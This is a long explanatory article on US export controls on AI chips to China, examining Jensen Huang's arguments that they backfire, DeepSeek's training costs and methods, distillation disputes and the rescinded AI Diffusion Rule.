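# Jensen Huang's case against US chip export controls, and the replies to it

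## The US chip controls and Huang's argument that they backfire

Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get a government licence before selling the most powerful AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has changed the limits several times since. The policy's best-known critic is Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips. Huang argues that the controls backfire because China's AI industry advances anyway and the restrictions shield Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor in their home market. Supporters of the controls reply that China's AI industry would be more advanced if it had more American chips.

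### What the rules restrict

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that performs a huge number of multiplications and additions at once. Developers use these chips both to train models and to run them. In training, thousands of chips share the work of adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The chips constantly exchange results, so training speed depends on the links between them as well as on how fast each one calculates. When a chip runs a finished model, it produces an answer piece by piece and fetches parameters from memory for each piece, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer.

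The BIS rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence for any chip if its links carried at least 600 gigabytes per second and its computing score was at least 4,800. The score, which BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP), is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, met both conditions. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and it performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992. The rule also restricted chip-making equipment. BIS gave mainly military reasons, saying that China could use such chips to develop weapons and speed up military planning, but it also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead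 as possible" in technologies like these.

The rule restricted only chips that exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links alone. It did so with the A800 and then the H800, which matched the flagship H100's speed at AI arithmetic but cut its link speed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a chip, and added a lower tier starting at 2,400. It also added a limit on performance density (TPP divided by chip area) to stop buyers from getting round the rule with many small chips.

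Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is about 15% of the H100's. This makes it a poor chip for training, but its memory is faster than the H100's, so it is fairly good for running models. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 too. In *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), published by the technology newsletter Stratechery, Huang said there was "not much left to cut".

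### Timeline

The dates below from late 2025 onward come mainly from ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), and Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

- 7 October 2022: BIS requires licences for the A100, the H100 and similar chips.
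- 17 October 2023: BIS drops the test of link speed, which brings in the A800 and H800.
- 13 January 2025: the Biden administration announces the AI Diffusion Rule, with chip limits for most countries.
- 27 January 2025: Nvidia's shares plunge after the Chinese company DeepSeek releases a strong reasoning model.
- April 2025: the Trump administration stops H20 sales to China.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it is rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, before companies have to comply.
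- August 2025: the White House signals looser limits on the H20, but The National (2025) later cites reports that China has blocked its import.
- 8 December 2025: Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the stronger H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.
- January 2026: BIS starts to review H200 applications case by case.
- May 2026: Washington has by now licensed H200 sales to select Chinese clients, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* (2026).
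- 12 November 2026: Huang's resignation becomes public, amid a scandal over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over chip smuggling. Nvidia reinstates him eleven days later.
- 17 November 2026: Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, says the company has stopped shipping H200-generation chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter.
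- 1 and 3 December 2026: House members question Huang in private, then the Senate Banking Committee questions him in public.

### China is close behind, and denial spurs it on

Huang made his case piece by piece over 2025, to reporters, investors and Washington audiences. It contains five claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

He made the first point to reporters on 30 April 2025, during the Hill and Valley Forum, a Washington meeting of technology executives and legislators. "China is right behind us," he said. "We're very, very close." King and Hordern (2025) report in *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports* that he singled out Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that also designs the Ascend AI chips. In early November the Financial Times quoted him as saying that China was going to win the AI race. Within hours, Nvidia published a softer version,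 in which he said that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that America had to win by racing ahead.

A month later John Hamre, head of the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), asked him whether America was really losing. "It was a very good headline," Huang replied. He then compared the two countries across five layers of AI, as recorded in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He said China has twice as much energy as America and builds data centres far faster, while America is "generations ahead" in chips and perhaps six months ahead in the best models. China leads in open-source models, he said, and its public is much keener on AI, which should help the country apply the technology.

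This version is more useful than the headline because readers can check each layer separately. Test scores for the best Chinese and American models, tracked over several years, would confirm or refute the six-month gap. Production volumes and chip performance would do the same for the hardware claim. If China is generations behind in chips but only six months behind in models, chips may matter less than US policy assumes, Chinese developers may be getting American chips some other way, or a shortage may take years to affect models. Huang has leaned towards the view that China has enough chips. He told investors in May 2025 that it already had the compute to train and deploy advanced models, and in July he told Chinese state television that the country's AI would advance even without Nvidia, according to Geopolitechs (2025).

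Huang's second claim is that the controls spur on Chinese firms and the state that backs them. At the Computex trade fair in Taiwan in May 2025, he said that the controls had given local companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to speed up, according to a transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). At CSIS he said that China's chip industry was doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30%. At those rates, an industry one tenth the size of its rival would catch up in about five years. But Huang gave no source for the doubling, and rapid growth is easier from a small base.

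The larger difficulty is that Beijing was backing its chip industry long before there were any controls on AI chips. It set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan the year after. The claim holds only if state funding, orders or output rose above the earlier trend after October 2022. Orders are the most promising place to look, since a Chinese AI company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to accept worse ones. When Stratechery asked Huang whether the restrictions had made DeepSeek's work better, he answered that "there's no question we spur them", but then said he had "fully expected China to be there every step of the way", in which case the controls cannot have made much difference.

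### The platform with the most developers wins

The third claim carries most of the theory. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's software platform, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes work. Huang described to Stratechery how this turns into a lasting advantage, in what he called a "positive feedback system":

1. Nvidia sells chips, and the number of machines that run CUDA (the installed base) grows.
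2. Developers prefer the platform with the largest installed base, because their work then reaches the most users.
3. As more developers join, the models and applications on the platform improve.
4. Better software makes the chips more valuable, so customers buy more of them, and the loop starts again from a larger base.

At CSIS he added that worldwide sales also pay for the research behind the next generation of chips.

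Huang argues that if China is taken out of this loop, its developers will write for Huawei's Ascend chips instead, and the same four steps will begin to work for Huawei. Once the Chinese platform is good enough, Chinese companies will export it. His precedent is 5G. By his account, Huawei built up scale on a billion phone users at home and then sold to the countries of the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure abroad. "The platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally," he said on Nvidia's earnings call of 28 May 2025, as quoted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*.

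This kind of feedback is familiar in computing and is a large part of why Nvidia is so hard to displace. It is less clear how much of it depends on China. Huang relies on the claim that half of the world's AI researchers are there, but he has stated it in two ways. On the earnings call, he said half were "based there". In the Stratechery interview, he said half "are Chinese", and in his next answer he pointed out that many researchers from China work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. An export rule won't make a Chinese researcher at OpenAI write software for Ascend chips, so the feedback depends on the share of researchers based in China, which must be less than half if half of all researchers are Chinese and many of them work abroad.

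Beijing also influences whether Nvidia can sell chips in China. Huang joked at CSIS that Nvidia was the first company in history "banned on both sides". If China intends to replace Nvidia regardless of what Washington permits, American sales can delay the Chinese loop but not prevent it.

The best evidence for the platform claim would be Chinese developers releasing models for Ascend first, followed by foreign data centres buying Ascend chips and foreign programmers writing for them. The claim looks much weaker if Chinese developers still choose CUDA whenever they can get it, or if Huawei cannot make enough chips to export many. It would also be weaker if developers could easily move models between chips, because winning developers would then no longer mean winning hardware sales.

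### Lost sales, and who gains from the controls

Huang's fourth claim is that the controls deprive America of income, tax revenue and jobs. He told Stratechery that the H20 ban had cost Nvidia a $5.5 billion write-off and $15 billion of sales, and had probably cost the US $3 billion in taxes. Nvidia reported later that month that the charge was $4.5 billion. The tax figure looks high if he meant corporate income tax, because at the federal rate of 21%, Nvidia would have needed about $14 billion of profit on those $15 billion of sales. He also guessed that the whole Chinese market would be worth $50 billion in 2026, including sales by Chinese suppliers.

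No one disputes that the controls have reduced Nvidia's sales to some extent. Whether the US loses as much as Nvidia depends on how the manufacturing capacity is used instead. ABC News reports that AI chips are in short supply. Factories can use capacity freed from Chinese orders to make chips for other buyers. Huang answers that no other market can replace China. Nvidia's total sales in quarters when it could not fill all its orders would help settle this. Huang has not yet said how many jobs are affected.

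The claim is also in tension with the first one. Each lost sale either left China without that compute or went to a Chinese rival. Supporters of the controls hope for the first outcome and Huang warns of the second, but if China mostly went without the compute, it did not have all the chips it needed.

Nvidia has a financial interest in winning this argument, and so do some of its opponents. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has campaigned for tighter controls and competes with Chinese AI companies for customers. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House's top science official accused the Chinese startup Moonshot of training its own model on the outputs of Anthropic's (distillation) and said that it had probably used Nvidia chips to do so. Rules that limit Moonshot's compute help Anthropic's business and may leave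 more chips for American buyers. These interests are a reason to check each side's numbers, but they do not show which side is right.

### Why market share cannot show that the controls failed

Huang presented his fifth claim as proof. At Computex he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% at the start of the Biden administration, four years earlier, to 50%. He said the rest had gone to Chinese technology and "nothing changed", since Chinese researchers were still doing AI research. He concluded that "the export control was a failure".

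Huang's argument conflates two claims: that the controls did not stop Chinese AI, and that they did not slow it. DeepSeek's models alone are enough to establish the first. Establishing the second requires comparing China's progress with what it would have been with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the evidence has to be indirect: how much compute China has, whether its developers complain of shortages, and how the gap between the best US and Chinese models changes over time. The distinction matters because Sullivan's stated aim was a large lead, which the controls could preserve even if they did not stop Chinese AI.

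Market share is not evidence for or against either proposition. Suppose that without controls Chinese buyers would have bought 100 units of compute in a year, 95 from Nvidia and 5 from Chinese firms. Under the controls they get 60, half from Nvidia and half from Chinese firms. Nvidia's share has dropped from 95% to 50% and Chinese chipmakers sell six times as much, yet China has 40% less compute than it would have had without the controls. If the total under the controls were 200 units, Nvidia's share could still be 50%, but China would have twice as much compute as without them.

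A simpler objection is that a control on Nvidia's chips lowers Nvidia's share by design. By Huang's measure, a ban that nobody evaded would be the worst possible failure, because it would reduce that share to zero. Huang also measures the decline from the start of the Biden administration, almost two years before the first rule, so some of it may have come before the controls.

The fall in Nvidia's share is decent evidence that Chinese suppliers have gained customers at its expense, which matters for the platform claim. Total compute is a better measure of the effect on Chinese AI as a whole. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued in a December 2025 letter that China remained far behind in total computing power (*Moolenaar*, 2025).

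### The case before Congress in December 2026

Huang had softened his argument by the time Congress questioned him. In June 2026 he told shareholders that Nvidia would put national security ahead of sales (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*). In his statement to House members on 1 December, he accepted that security must set some boundaries on chip sales and asked that American companies be free to compete within them. According to ABC News, he still maintained that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build its own industry, and that America could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". A total ban is easier to argue against than the controls he had called a failure in 2025, which always left some weaker chips on sale or open to licensing.

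Two days later, Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee three principles in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). The first was that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. The second was that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The third was that open models, which anyone can download and modify, are important to America's freedom to innovate. He added that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. Under questioning, he conceded that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

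The first principle repeats the platform claim. The second, that America should have more chips than anyone else, goes further than Huang's request at CSIS a year earlier that American companies have "the best and first". It implies that the quantity of compute matters, which is the measure Moolenaar had used. It sets no specific limit on how many chips China may have, as long as America has more.

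## DeepSeek, Nvidia's share-price fall and the claim that scarcity breeds efficiency

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17%, wiping out $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in stock-market history according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*. The trigger was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had released a reasoning model called R1 a week earlier. R1 was built on another model, DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek said had cost less than $6 million to train. DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had cut down to satisfy the first US rule. If that was enough to come close to the best American models, the controls seemed to have achieved little, and they might even have led Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

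### What investors concluded

Investors had valued Nvidia on the assumption that better models would need ever more chips, and DeepSeek's figures suggested that the models might need far fewer. That fear also drove down shares in companies that sell or run data-centre computers. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer each fell by at least 8.7%, NBC DFW reported, and the Nasdaq lost 3.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

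That day Nvidia praised DeepSeek's work in a statement quoted by DatacenterDynamics, and said the work relied on "compute that is fully export control compliant". The statement implied that Nvidia had not broken the rules, but also that chips the rules had allowed were good enough to build a leading model.

Some people thought the market had got it wrong. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, questioned that same evening whether DeepSeek threatened Nvidia as much as many assumed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published the same week, Dario Amodei called the size of the fall "baffling". Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and wants Nvidia to sell fewer chips to China, so he had no obvious reason to defend its share price.

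They were right about demand. Nvidia's shares fell further during the tariff scare of April 2025, but in July the company became the first to be worth $4 trillion. The amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. When companies learned to train models more cheaply, they trained bigger ones and ran them more.

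### What the $5.6 million paid for

The cost figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek published a month before the crash. The main training run took 2.664 million GPU hours (one chip working for one hour), teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million hours comes to $5.576 million. The work would take about 57 days on 2,048 chips.

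The figure is plausible, but it covers much less than many readers thought. DeepSeek's engineers said it left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, and it prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for two months, though a company that owns its chips pays for them upfront. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips (which include the H100, H800 and H20). He puts their cost at around $1 billion, roughly 180 times the headline figure, but adds that outsiders can't be sure of the number.

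The figure also excludes R1. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Amodei guessed that this step was "probably very cheap", because the technique was new and a little spending still produced large gains. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of this step at $294,000.

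The popular comparison, $6 million against the billions that American companies spend, therefore sets one training run against whole companies' budgets. Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he compares with V3, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was still a good deal cheaper. Its engineers saved calculation, memory and communication between chips in several ways:

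- V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many specialised parts. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves a lot of calculation, but the parts sit on different chips, so the chips have to send each other more data.
- As a model writes, it keeps data about every earlier token in memory. V3 keeps a compressed version, a technique called multi-head latent attention.
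- Most of the multiplications in training use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed, and it also saves memory. In trials on smaller models, it changed the training error by less than 0.25%.
- The links between chips in the same server are about three times as fast as those between servers. The engineers therefore let each token travel to at most four servers.
- V3's design would have had the chips spend about as long exchanging data as calculating. A scheduling method called DualPipe makes them do both at once, so that they rarely sit waiting.

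### Did the shortage cause the efficiency?

The H800's main handicap was its slow links between chips, and much of DeepSeek's engineering reduced the communication that depended on them. The engineers called bandwidth "a critical bottleneck" in training models of this kind. They also saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, which splits single calculations across several chips and relies heavily on the links Nvidia had slowed. Huang was answering a question from Stratechery about DeepSeek's handling of memory and bandwidth when he said "there's no question we spur them".

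That is decent evidence that the controls affected how DeepSeek designed its training, but weaker evidence that they made DeepSeek more efficient overall. Mixture-of-experts models strain the links between chips of any kind. The four-server limit reduces traffic between servers, and American companies with H100s typically had server-to-server links of the same speed. Those companies had reasons to look for similar savings, and they could put the money saved on one model towards a better one.

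Amodei argues that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling training costs. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay, so an equally good model should have cost a third to a quarter as much. He considers V3 worse than Sonnet, by an amount equivalent to halving the training budget. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

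Eight times V3's cost is about $45 million, so if Sonnet cost less than that, V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted. But Amodei doesn't give Sonnet's exact cost, and the result depends heavily on his guess that costs fall by a factor of four a year. His former team at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 would be cheaper than the trend predicted. He thinks progress has sped up since, which is plausible, but an outsider can't confirm from his essay that V3's cost was in line with the trend.

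He also denies that DeepSeek was particularly short of chips. If it had 50,000, it had perhaps a half or a third as many as the major American AI companies. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Supporters of the controls often cite this, and it does count against the idea that the restrictions benefited DeepSeek, since Liang evidently thought more chips would have helped. A shortage can make engineers more inventive and still leave them worse off than if they had had the chips.

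Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, and Amodei thinks DeepSeek's were probably shipped before then. V3 is therefore good evidence against the first rule but little evidence about the stricter rules that followed, because DeepSeek was still using chips that those rules would have blocked.

### Why better methods need not replace chips

Even if scarcity did make Chinese developers more efficient, the controls wouldn't necessarily have failed. Suppose a country's usable compute is its number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. American developers have 70 chips, Chinese developers have 10, and everyone's efficiency is 1. Then a Chinese company finds a way to double efficiency.

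| Stage | American usable compute | Chinese usable compute | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 70 | 10 | 7 to 1 |
| Only Chinese developers use the method | 70 | 20 | 3.5 to 1 |
| American developers adopt it | 140 | 20 | 7 to 1 |

The discovery helps China catch up only until American developers copy it. DeepSeek published its main methods, and Amodei expected American companies to adopt any they didn't already have. The chip numbers are invented, but the ratio is realistic. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These figures count chips by location, so they leave out Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

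The argument fails if the method stays secret, since the lead then remains at 3.5 to 1. Secrecy probably helps the American side more, because its leading companies publish less than DeepSeek does. Some methods are also less useful to the other side even when they are public. A trick for coping with slow links does little for a company with fast ones, so such a trick can win back some of what the controls took away.

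Diminishing returns would also weaken the argument. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points, so a sevenfold lead adds about 17 points, and still does when both sides double their efficiency. If the curve flattened near the top, the same lead would add fewer and fewer points.

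The most serious exception is a task that requires only a fixed level of ability. Once a model is good enough to do it, a rival's better model doesn't take that ability away, and more efficient methods reduce the number of chips the task requires. Cyberattacks may be such a task. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, although it was not the best model in the world at the time. A lead in chips is more useful when the two sides compete directly, or when only the best model can do the job.

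Huang has argued that DeepSeek increased the need for chips. A reasoning model like R1 works through a problem at length before it answers, which takes far more calculation than answering at once. At Computex in May 2025 he said that DeepSeek had raised the compute needed by "maybe 100 to 1000 times", according to Tom's Hardware. The figure was a loose guess, but the argument was a good answer to the investors who had sold Nvidia's shares in January. It fits less well with his claim that China already had all the compute it needed. If every answer takes 100 times as much calculation, a country that is short of chips must either serve far fewer users or limit how much calculation goes into each answer.

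### How far behind Chinese models are

In December 2025 Huang estimated America's lead in AI models at about six months. Measurements from late 2026 suggest his estimate was reasonable, though the size of the lead depends on the test.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index of general ability, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads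 in open-weight models, as Huang had said.

Other measures show larger gaps. On a general index compiled by Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. An earlier analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

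It is difficult to say whether the gap is shrinking. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Another analysis, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the gap fell from almost ten months at the time of DeepSeek-V3 to between two and three and a half months. Yet in the 17-test analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of R1. V3 and R1 came out only a month apart, so the trend depends a lot on which one is the starting point.

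All of these figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider.

Even so, the gap is smaller than the difference in chips would suggest. If methods become four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guesses, and each country's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate Epoch AI found for new capacity, then usable compute grows tenfold a year. A country with a seventh of the leader's compute should then be about ten months behind, but most of the measured gaps are between three and seven months. This calculation is rough, and there are innocent explanations for the smaller gap. For instance, American chips are divided among several rival companies, and many of them serve customers instead of training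 new models. But Chinese developers may also be getting help from the American models.

### Distillation

That help would come through distillation, which means training on those models' outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of compute because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it.

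In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and two other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory (2026), they allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, in breach of the developers' terms of use. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained this way.

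The accusation is less convincing for the models that caused the crash in January 2025. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, but most of them did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek later released under the same names. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough for DeepSeek to have used them for the original models, but the list does not establish that it did.

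Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to AsiaOne. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself. The main dispute is over how much of Chinese models' progress it explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side has published a way to separate the effect of distillation from that of the other factors, and both have an interest in the answer.

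If Washington is right, Huang's observation that China is close behind is true but supports his conclusion less well. A developer that learns from the leader's answers can follow closely but may not be able to overtake, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. China's progress would also depend partly on access to American models, which American companies can try to cut off.

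But distillation is awkward for supporters of the controls too, because it lets Chinese companies benefit from calculations done on American chips that they could not buy. In the example of the 70 and 10 chips, the American lead returned because both sides could adopt the new method, but distillation mainly helps whoever is behind, since the leader has no stronger model to copy. Chinese companies would still need chips to train and run the resulting models, and distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. If American companies blocked most distillation and the gap then grew well beyond six months, that would be strong evidence for Washington's account. If the gap stayed the same, Huang's view that Chinese researchers would have made the same progress anyway would look much more plausible.

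## Nvidia's campaign against the AI Diffusion Rule and the dispute over diverted chips

Distillation is only one way for Chinese companies to benefit from American chips they cannot buy. They can also obtain the chips through another country or rent time on them in a foreign data centre. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to block these routes with the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered almost the whole world. Nvidia opposed the rule from the day it came out, and the Trump administration dropped it two days before companies had to comply. The two sides also disagreed about whether Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of this, but in December 2026 he told the Senate that he believed it was happening.

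### What the rule would have done

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, then made exceptions. These depended mainly on which of three groups the buyer's country belonged to:

- Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could go on buying without a licence if they promised not to pass the chips on.
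- China, Russia and the other countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau. The existing restrictions stayed as they were.
- Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. BIS would normally approve licences for these countries until they reached a cap.

Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the cap equalled about 49,900 H100s. The law firm Perkins Coie also arrived at roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

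| Limit in the middle group | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders in a year, with no licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One country whose government gives security assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One approved operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

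The country cap was less strict than it looked, because chips owned by approved data-centre operators did not count towards it. A country with three such operators could have hosted almost a million H100s by 2027. Operators had to meet security conditions and disclose their ties to China to win approval. BIS set their limits about twelve months behind the size of the computer clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

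Operators from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a single approval to build in any country outside the embargoed group. They could put no more than 25% of their computing power outside these 19 countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

The rule's other new control was on model weights, the trained parameters that anyone with enough chips can copy and run. Exporting the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for destinations outside the allied group. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open one. Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet.

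### What the industry objected to

Nvidia published its objections on 13 January 2025, the day the administration announced the rule. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass", drafted in secret, that would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for security. He also objected that it would control technology already found in gaming PCs. This objection was weak because BIS had extended an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so sellers could ship even powerful gaming cards to most of the world without a licence.

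The complaint about process was stronger, because BIS had issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Comments were due on 15 May, the day companies had to start complying. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, said it was "deeply disappointed" that the administration had rushed out such a large change days before a new president took office.

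Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at Oracle, had attacked the draft a week earlier. He predicted it would be among the most destructive rules ever to hit American technology and shrink the market for American chip firms by 80%. That figure is hard to believe, since most of the world's AI compute goes to the United States, where the rule imposed no cap. But Oracle had a particular reason to worry about the 7% limit, because it had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia the previous October.

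Microsoft reacted more calmly, saying in January that it could comply with the security standards. In February its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to keep those standards but drop the caps. The difference is understandable, since the system of approved operators favoured companies like Microsoft, while every cap limited Nvidia's sales, whichever cloud company bought the chips. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* described those eligible to import chips under the system as mainly the giant American cloud companies.

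Huang's platform argument, that developers and customers settle on whichever chips sell most widely, is stronger against the Diffusion Rule than against the controls on China. Beijing may push Nvidia out whatever Washington does, but India and the Gulf states wanted to buy American chips. A cap gave them a reason to look for another supplier, though its effect depended on whether Huawei had chips to spare.

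Nvidia made its case mostly through Huang. Disclosure filings show that it spent less than $1 million on federal lobbying in 2024, a small fraction of what Microsoft or Oracle spent. Huang met Trump at the White House on 31 January 2025, and on 30 April he publicly urged the president to change the rule.

### The case for the rule

BIS argued that controls on China alone were too easy to evade, because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries elsewhere to buy controlled chips. A worldwide licence requirement would let it see where large quantities of chips were going and refuse suspicious orders. It also wanted the largest training clusters, and the models trained on them, to stay in places where theft and diversion were less likely.

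Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, described the bargain behind this in an analysis published the day after the announcement. America dominated the supply of AI chips, so it could demand better security from foreign data centres in return for access to them. That works only while buyers have no good alternative, but Heim thought China would struggle to export many chips in the near future. If he was right, the rule's supporters had some years to use that advantage before Huang's warning came true.

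Anthropic also backed the rule, in a comment to the Commerce Department that it published on 30 April. It wanted BIS to lower the limit of 1,700 H100s on small orders, which it thought smugglers could exploit, and asked Congress to give BIS more money for enforcement. It also suggested letting middle-group countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments.

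Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggled hardware. "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI," its spokesperson said. The criticism was fair, since Anthropic had a commercial interest in its rivals' chip supply, but Nvidia did not answer Anthropic's evidence, which included smuggling cases from Chinese customs and press reports.

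### Why the Trump administration dropped it

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Its main reasons were that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

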